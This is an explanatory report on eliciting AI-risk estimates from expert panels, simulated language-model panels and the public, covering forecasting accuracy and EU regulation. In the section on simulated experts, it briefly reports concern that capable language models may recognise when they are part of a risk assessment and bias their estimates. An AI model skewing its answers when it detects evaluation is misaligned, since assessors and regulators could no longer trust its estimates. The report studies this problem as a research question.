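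The critic noted another problem with the original wording. The panel would choose the closest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in that description had come true. For example, AI might match the best software engineers without having cured any cancers.

The institute accepted the criticism and revised the report's description of what the numbers measure, without changing the numbers. In the revised version, 23% is the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

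Wave 9 experts gave a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid. To find how much this scenario adds to the overall risk, an assessor has to multiply the 5% by the chance of rapid progress. The 23% from the first report is an expected share of votes, so it can't be used as that chance.

A question about a future vote can still produce a probability if it includes a threshold. In Wave 8, the institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as affordable AI that outperforms a professional at about the 90th percentile of their occupation in almost all non-physical work. The median expert answered 80%, which is a probability because the panel will either reach that majority or not.

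## Language models in place of experts and stakeholders

Researchers would have to put the same questions to several panels to measure how much a panel's make-up affects its estimates, and many cannot afford even one panel. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Some researchers therefore simulate a panel by having language models answer as experts or stakeholders might.

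### How a simulated panel works

Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz proposed the method in *Scalable Delphi* in February 2026. They gave a language model a persona (a short description of the expert it should answer as) and the evidence on a question. Their five cybersecurity personas include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona produces an estimate, a range and written reasons. The rounds then run as in any Delphi study, with another instance of a language model as mediator. The panel's answer is the mean of the final estimates, and the whole process takes minutes.

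Researchers can also rerun the panel with one thing changed, because a language model, unlike a human expert, doesn't remember its earlier answers unless researchers supply them. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a 2019 study in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When they added observations from after 2018 to the briefing, the median estimates of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fell by 11% to 28%. Updating the original study in the usual way would have meant reconvening the experts.

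### Estimates that researchers can check

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on known numbers, because no data exist on how often criminals will succeed with future AI. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks (BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym) with published success rates for various AI agents. They hid each result in turn, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The tests used GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The correlations between estimated and actual success rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

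On BountyBench, both models had correlations above 0.9, but averaging the other agents' results on the same type of task already gives 0.79. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers compared the panels with the average of all the other agents. Beating this baseline proves little, because its correlation with the hidden results is always −1. If n results add up to T and the hidden one is x, the average of the others is (T − x)/(n − 1), which falls linearly as x rises.

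The second test was whether estimates improved with more evidence. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers removed all names and descriptions, and above 0.85 when they supplied them. The models could have memorised the Cybench results, which were public before their training data ended. Lorenz and Fritz take the low starting correlation as a sign that they had not, but a model that had memorised the results would show the same jump, because it would need the agents' names to retrieve them. BountyBench and CyberGym are better evidence, because both appeared after the training data ended.

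### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation shows whether estimates rise and fall with the true values, but not whether they are too high or too low overall.

| | True chance | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Attack B | 4% | 40% | 3% |
| Attack C | 6% | 60% | 5% |
| **Correlation with the true chance** | | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Panel 1 has a perfect correlation although all its estimates are ten times too high. A company deciding which attack to prepare for first could safely use those estimates. A regulator who wants to know whether any attack succeeds more than 10% of the time would do much better with Panel 2.

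On the benchmarks, the simulated panels' estimates were also close to the right level. However, the panels had seen the other agents' results, from which they could roughly infer a missing one. Assessors have no comparable results for real attacks. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider it unproven that simulated experts' estimates of cyber risk are accurate in absolute terms. They add that human estimates are an uncertain standard for comparison, because groups of experts disagree.

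### Simulated panels and human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the malware question from SaferAI's pilot study. The pilot's two panels of human experts, A and B, gave estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The estimates from GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from Panel A's by only 5.0 points.

This reflects the disagreement between the human panels as much as the quality of the simulation. If GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Panel A, it must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from Panel A, with higher estimates, whereas Panel B's estimates were lower than Panel A's. The two panels had only nine experts between them, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

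On one task, the simulated panels estimated the criminals' chance of success at 51% to 61%, while the human experts estimated it at 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the recorded solving time made this task look harder than it was. The language models may not have adjusted for this.

SaferAI made a broader comparison in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It gave five personas, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same ransomware questions as its nine human experts. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

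Such differences compound because SaferAI's model multiplies its main factors, and three of the four are quantities. If simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of the three, the expected damage would be one eighth (0.5³) of the human estimate, even if all the probabilities matched. In some of SaferAI's results, the increase in total damage due to AI was more than ten times larger with human experts than with simulated ones.

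The simulated experts also differed less from each other and expressed less uncertainty, especially about very capable AI. The human experts gave more weight to extreme losses as the AI became more capable, but the simulated experts did not. Some of the simulated experts' estimates fell when the AI could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because SaferAI stated in its instructions that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

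Narrow ranges can distort the expected damage as well as understate the uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose an attack without AI most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $27 million, with a mean of $6 million. If a simulated expert keeps $2 million as the most likely cost with AI but gives a range of $1 million to $3 million, the mean falls to $2 million. AI then seems to make attacks less harmful, although the most likely cost hasn't changed.

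SaferAI believes that something like this happened in two of the eight risk models for which it had only simulated experts. In both models, which cover espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage was lower with current AI than without AI. The simulated experts' written reasons suggest another cause, which is that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down.

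An assessor can't correct for these errors by raising every quantity by a fixed percentage, because the errors vary between language models. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates of quantities were fairly close to the human estimates, while Opus 4.1's were higher for the most capable AI. Their check is not fully independent, since Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's study and both comparisons use the same nine people.

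### One model behind several voices

Averaging estimates helps little when panellists make the same mistakes, and five personas on one language model have a great deal in common. On SaferAI's questions, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

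The choice of personas also mattered little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas on the malware question, the estimates changed by only two or three points. If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five personas leaves 92% of the error variance of a single persona, and averaging a thousand leaves 90%.

One of SaferAI's questions shows how a shared mistake arises. It was about the average ransom among victims who pay, which was $550,000 before criminals used AI. The briefing also included the fact that only 30% of victims pay. With both language models, four of the five personas wrongly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000 instead of $550,000. An assessor who saw eight out of ten "experts" agree might have trusted the answer.

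The mistake was easy to find in the written reasoning, however, and after Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. They recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the differences between language models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow. Using models from several companies should therefore help, although both models made the same mistake in this case.

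Jackson and colleagues also describe a problem they call circularity, in which the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system as those being assessed. As language models become more capable, they may recognise when they are part of a risk assessment, which could bias their estimates. Adding more personas would not help with this either. They do not rule out simulated experts, given how scarce human ones are, but they call for rigorous validation and human oversight.

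### Stakeholders generated by a language model

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, applied a similar idea to stakeholders. They chose three AI systems, which affect whether a patient has surgery, whether a car's passengers arrive safely, and whether a bank blocks a transaction. GPT-4o listed nine stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, patients and family members for the medical one. The researchers added each stakeholder to a description of the system, for example "surgeons using" the diagnosis assistant, and had the description reworded in six ways. For each version, a language model then picked the risks that applied from an IBM catalogue.

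The researchers counted a risk for a stakeholder only if the model picked it for every rewording that produced any risks. If a risk counted for some stakeholders but not others, they recorded a conflict.

| AI system | Stakeholders | Risks | Conflicts | Share of risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |

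The system also generates reasons for each verdict, so users can see why two stakeholders disagree. For instance, one might accept a risk because a human reviews every decision, while another objects despite the review.

The conflict rates may partly reflect the strict rule that a risk counts for a stakeholder only if the model picks it for all six wordings. Suppose stakeholders make no difference, and the model picks a certain risk 90% of the time for any wording. It would then pick that risk for all six wordings with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the risk would count for about half of the stakeholders by chance. With nine stakeholders, a conflict would be almost certain. The researchers could have measured this effect by running the same stakeholder several times and counting the "conflicts".

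They also dropped a ninth stakeholder in fraud detection because the model found no risks for it. A stakeholder who sees no risk where others do is clearly in conflict with them, so including this one might have raised the number of conflicts.

Yadav and colleagues did not check any of the results against real people. They acknowledge that generated stakeholders may not capture the complexity of the real world, and they leave feedback from real stakeholders to future work. The study therefore shows that a language model's answers change with the stakeholder in the prompt, but not that real surgeons and patients disagree about these risks.

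By contrast, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used laypeople's ratings to adjust and test a language model. The laypeople had rated 234 stories about harm from AI, with six or seven people per story. The model's ratings were not significantly closer to those of any one demographic group, but with so few raters per story, the test could have missed real differences.

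### How well personas reproduce group opinion

Research on general opinion surveys suggests that language models simulating stakeholders will often come fairly close to a group's answers but misjudge how groups differ. Suppose 30% of parents, 35% of older patients and 70% of chronically ill patients would accept more false alarms from triage software. A simulation that swapped the last two figures would have the correct average across the three groups, but a hospital that used it would misunderstand both older and chronically ill patients.

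da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured both aspects. They compared simulated and real answers to questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, for more than 600 groups defined by traits such as country, age and education. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median score for matching each group's answers was about 0.83. The median score for showing which groups resemble each other was only about 0.06.

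Simulated individuals can be unrealistic even when the totals are correct. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far real respondents to two US surveys were from the most similar simulated respondent, considering all their answers together. A second sample of real people would score about 1, and higher scores are worse. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Picking each answer at random from the real results, independently of the other answers, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. That method has the advantage of using the real answers, and some more capable models matched or beat it. None did as well as a statistical method that also reproduces how pairs of answers are related.

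Simulated answers are less accurate for some groups than for others. Pew Research Center reports that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Democrats better than Republicans. A study of Singapore, cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), found simulated answers more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. *Synthetic social data* (2025) points out that marginalised groups are often the least represented in training data, so their views are the most likely to be distorted. Assessors therefore have the least reason to trust a simulation when they know little about such a group and would gain the most from consulting it.

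### Consent, legitimacy and pre-testing

Even an accurate simulation of a patient cannot consent to a risk or hold a hospital to its promises. Of Fiorino's three reasons for participation, simulation can serve the substantive one by suggesting harms that experts have overlooked, but it cannot serve the normative one because the people who bear the risk still have no say. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), which used simulated stakeholders to suggest risks of AI companions, describes the method as a way to prepare for human discussion, not replace it. Simulated experts raise a milder version of this problem, since policymakers may distrust their estimates even if the estimates are accurate.

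These objections are much weaker if real people still answer the final questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested whether simulations can help organisers choose those questions. They gave GPT-4.1 profiles of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, including each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions in July 2026, before 1,161 residents answered them, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

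| What the simulation ranked the questions by | Rank correlation with the real survey |
|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 |
| How much answers vary | 0.31 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

Two simple statistical methods scored only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer, so the simulation added useful information. The low figure for political differences is partly due to noise, because even two random halves of the real sample correlated at only 0.35. Individual predictions could still be far off. For example, the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had.

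A hospital with thirty possible questions for its patients and room for only ten could use simulated patients to find the questions that nearly everyone would answer at the top of the scale. It should not drop a question just because the simulated patients agree, since real patients may disagree, and their disagreement could be what the hospital most needs to know.

A trial run can also expose unclear wording, as it did with the ransom question. Bafna and colleagues tested the choice of questions rather than their wording, so we don't know how often language models and people misread the same sentences. But rewording a question after a false alarm takes the organisers only a few minutes, whereas they can lose an expert's answers if the expert misunderstands a question in the real study, as happened in SaferAI's pilot.

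## How accurate the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public have been

Researchers can check a panel's probabilities only after the events have happened or failed to happen, which for most AI risks is years away. But forecasters have also answered many questions about AI progress, and the outcomes of some are now known.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

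Brier score = (p − o)².

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Forecast | Score if it goes offline | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Forecaster B | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the software goes offline, A gets the better score. B may still have been closer to the true chance, since events with a 40% chance happen often. Researchers therefore average the scores over many questions.

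The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance is q, somebody who answers p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only if p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. If the true chance of an outage is 60%, A and B can each expect a score of 0.28, while someone who answered 60% could expect 0.24.

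With enough answers, researchers can also check calibration, for example whether the events a forecaster gave a 20% chance happened a fifth of the time. Large groups often do well on this test. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

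Forecasts of a rare catastrophe cannot be tested this way. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and another put it at 2%. If none happens by then, they score 0.0144 and 0.0004, both close to the perfect score of 0. A reader who found them equally credible at first should then be only 53% confident in the second forecaster, because both thought this outcome was likely (88% and 98%). Ten years without a catastrophe would raise that confidence from 50% to 50.3% if the risk were spread evenly over the period. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to help anyone choose between the forecasts.

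Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in forecasting tournaments, and that it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes.

### The tournament of 2022

The figures of 12% and 2% are roughly the median forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 169 participants, about half of them experts and half superforecasters, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

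The organisers wanted the two groups to learn from each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that they competed in teams for money, and that the organisers planned to combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill in a shared estimate.

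*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

Delphi panels, by contrast, usually converge. Sackman feared that people would conform when they saw that others disagreed, but the tournament shows that they do not always do so. Participants may have found it easier to hold out because each belonged to a large group that shared their view, whereas a dissenter on a Delphi panel may be alone. But the result also suggests that exchanging reasons may not settle disputes about AI risk.

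### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute published the accuracy results in September 2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

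| What AI achieved | Chance that experts gave it | Chance that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
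| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and one of 2.3% scores 0.95. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The four results are weaker evidence than they look because they are not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, and this probably raised all four.

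Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

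Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the gap between the middle of a ranking of 100 people and third from the bottom.

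Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This is good evidence for asking a panel instead of one specialist, although the median was not clearly more accurate than extending the current trend.

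### Whether good forecasters worry more or less

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others, so assessors could not use accuracy as a reason to favor one view of long-term risk over another.

This does not show that all long-run estimates are equally good. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation towards zero, and many of the questions were unrelated to AI.

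The experts foresaw more of AI's progress, which is some evidence for trusting them more about AI catastrophe in particular, since a technology that improves faster than expected may also become dangerous sooner. But four related test results are a small sample, and predicting that AI will win a mathematics medal is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

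### Sceptics and concerned experts look for a test

The institute also tried to find out what would change people's minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes this follow-up as an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

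The two sides looked together for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Even a good crux may not bring them closer to agreement, as an invented example shows.

| | Estimate now | Chance of a "yes" by 2030 | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

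Each person's current estimate has to equal the average of their estimates after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. For the concerned expert, 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. A "yes" would multiply the sceptic's estimate by two and a half but widen the gap between the two people from about 20 percentage points to about 35. Raising the sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and few events before 2030 could provide it.

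Part of the disagreement may be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), drawing on an interview with economist Ezra Karger about the institute's research, reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2200 and someone who never expects it would give similar answers to a question about 2100, but they might support different precautions.

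### A Millennium Prize Problem

Later events have also made some of the questions asked by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) out of date. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' forecasts for three deadlines. The last column shows how the median forecast scores if the answer is yes.

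| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 |

Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers, so on this question neither expertise nor a good forecasting record made much difference.

AI reached this milestone within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*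 (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the day after its release.

By any ordinary reading, the answer to the panel's question is yes, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* sets stricter formal terms. The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution is original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

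People could disagree about whether the solution to the fluid equations meets that last condition. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, and traces its strategy to earlier work by three mathematicians. The case for the Riemann proof is stronger, given Alpöge's account of Claude's part in it.

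The Clay Mathematics Institute may also be slow to evaluate the proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, says the announcement of the Riemann proof has enormous historic significance, but it also says that reaching rigorous human understanding will be arduous and defends an "unhurried" evaluation. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have resolved the question yet. If it decided that no sufficient report had appeared by the end of 2027, the first deadline would resolve as "no", and the median expert would receive an excellent score of 0.01 for that deadline even though AI had solved the problem more than a year earlier.

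Some panellists may have forecast when the prize would be awarded, although the question's terms require only a report of a solution. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, which made 2027 and 2030 seem almost impossible.

In their written reasons, sceptics relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years, or doubted that current AI could make deep conceptual breakthroughs. Those who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the one about fluids. They were right about which problem would be solved first, though a different company solved it.

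Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise does not prove that the panel was badly calibrated. The 2022 tournament and a later question from the same panel strengthen the case for poor calibration.

### Expecting too little

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

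However, the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post noted that earlier models had each solved only one, but had solved three between them. The jump therefore looks smaller if one counts the problems solved by at least one model instead of comparing single models.

The public's forecasts will probably prove less accurate than the experts' if AI keeps progressing this quickly. In the first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. One exception was the overall speed of AI progress. The public expected 26% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030, while experts expected 23% and superforecasters 14%.

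These results suggest that assessors should treat the dates experts forecast for new AI capabilities as more likely to be too late than too early. They do not justify raising every estimate of harm by the same amount, because criminals might adopt a new capability slowly or defenders might use it first.

De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, which scores forecasts as events unfold. A year earlier, De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had concluded that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. This progress makes simulated panels more credible for questions that resolve soon, but neither people nor AI systems have a track record of estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

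### Whether a list of harms can be accurate

Most participatory work cannot be given a Brier score, because it produces a list of harms or priorities without probabilities. An assessor could still check the list against what happens later. For example, if patients and physicians each listed possible harms from the triage software, and the hospital recorded 15 kinds of harm over the next two years, the assessor could count how many of the 15 each group had listed.

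| | Harms listed | Listed harms that occurred | Share of the list that occurred | Share of the 15 that the list contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 | 9 | 45% | 60% |
| Physicians | 10 | 7 | 70% | 47% |

The patients missed fewer harms than the physicians but raised more false alarms. For identifying risks, the last column matters more, because assessors can discard an unlikely harm later but cannot recover one that was never listed. However, long, vague lists also do better on that measure. An entry such as "patients may be treated unfairly" would match almost any complaint, so someone would have to decide in advance how specific a match must be.

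Incident records are an unreliable way to score forecasts of harm. The hospital's staff may log every software crash but never hear of a patient who gave up waiting and went home. A harm that only patients notice could then occur every week and still count as a false alarm. A warning can also count as a false alarm because people acted on it. If the developer fixes the software's trouble with accents because patients mentioned it, no incident follows, and the most useful entry on the list is scored as wrong.

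Priorities are even harder to score. In the wiki survey for OpenAI, participants voted on what mattered to them, so a statement's high rank can be justified even if the harm it describes never occurs.

None of the consultations and audits described earlier compared its list with later incidents, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The survey for OpenAI would be a reasonable place to start, because its 136 statements date from June 2023. Researchers could ask people who have not seen the scores to match incidents since then to the statements about specific harms. They would also need a baseline, such as a list copied from the incidents of 2022, just as the tournament compared its forecasters with simple rules. If that list did as well as the public's, the consultation would have added little predictive value.

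### Accuracy and the right to decide

The public scored poorly in the tournament, which is a good reason to give its probability estimates less weight than those of experts or superforecasters. But that score has no bearing on how much risk people should have to accept. If a forecaster says that the triage software has a 2% chance of causing a death this year and a patient replies that a 2% risk is too high to accept, no later event could prove the patient wrong, so the reply can't be given a Brier score.

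How large a risk is and whether it is acceptable are easy to confuse because the same person often answers both questions. When a physician who has predicted the software's errors well also calls them acceptable, listeners may trust that judgment because the predictions were good. Patients have every right to reject a risk, but they can still be wrong about how large it is, and a hospital that accepts their estimate as well as their decision might spend its money on the wrong problem.

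When forecasts conflict and no track record shows which is more accurate, choosing between them involves values. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe and costs a twentieth as much as the catastrophe would. On expected cost alone, it is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, so the experts' 12% estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' 2% would not. The government has to decide whether it would rather risk paying for an unnecessary precaution or going without a needed one, and skill at forecasting gives nobody a special right to make that decision for everyone else.

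## Use of both approaches in safety assessments and regulation

Laws on AI rarely specify whose estimate of a risk should count or who may accept that risk. In the EU, some companies and public bodies must assess the risks of their AI systems, but they choose most of their sources and largely judge the results themselves. Two guides, one from the Council of Europe and one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offer more advice on consultation but are not legally binding.

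| Text | Force in December 2026 | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 35 | Binding | Organisations must seek the views of people whose data they process, "where appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Binding from December 2027 | No duty to consult anyone |
| AI Act, Recital 96 | Explains the law, creates no duty | Suggests involving affected groups and independent experts |
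| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Names expert panels and lay consultations as possible methods |
| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Guidance | Stakeholder engagement is one of four parts |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Voluntary | Experts, users and affected communities, "as necessary" |

### A hospital that buys triage software

The AI Act will require a public hospital to assess the impact on fundamental rights before it first uses triage software. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the hospital must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the software, which groups are likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the software and what will happen if harm occurs. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

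The hospital can do all this without speaking to a patient. The European Commission's *Recital 96* states only that it "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups and independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on the questionnaire that hospitals and others will fill in. If the questionnaire asked whom the hospital had consulted, the hospital would still not have to consult anyone, but the authority would notice a blank answer.

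The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed the rules for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The hospital's clearest duty to consult patients comes from data protection law, which already applies. Organisations that process health data on a large scale must assess the impact on the people concerned and, where appropriate, seek their views. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, call this a significant requirement on paper, but note that official guidelines suggest a simple survey could be enough. A form in the waiting room might therefore satisfy the law. But the form would cover only the use of patients' data, and a patient may accept that use and still fear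 that the software will miss a heart attack.

Article 27 lets a hospital rely, in similar cases, on an earlier assessment, including one by the software's developer. This saves small hospitals a lot of work, but it can mean that nobody consults those hospitals' patients. Sloane and colleagues raised this problem of scale.

### Developers of the most capable models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice or by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

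Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to gathering information about each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The chapter lists eight methods, including web searches, reviews of incident databases, "expert interviews and/or panels", and participatory research such as lay interviews, surveys and community consultations. These methods are only examples, so a company can sign the chapter without using either expert panels or participatory research. After release, companies must monitor their models and take into account another list of examples, which includes frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders.

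The company also decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines and justifies its own criteria, applies them with a safety margin, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must tell the EU's AI Office whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences that decision, but it can meet this requirement by reporting that none does. Outsiders can thus supply evidence, but the Code of Practice gives them no vote on the release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities each company must allocate: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance.

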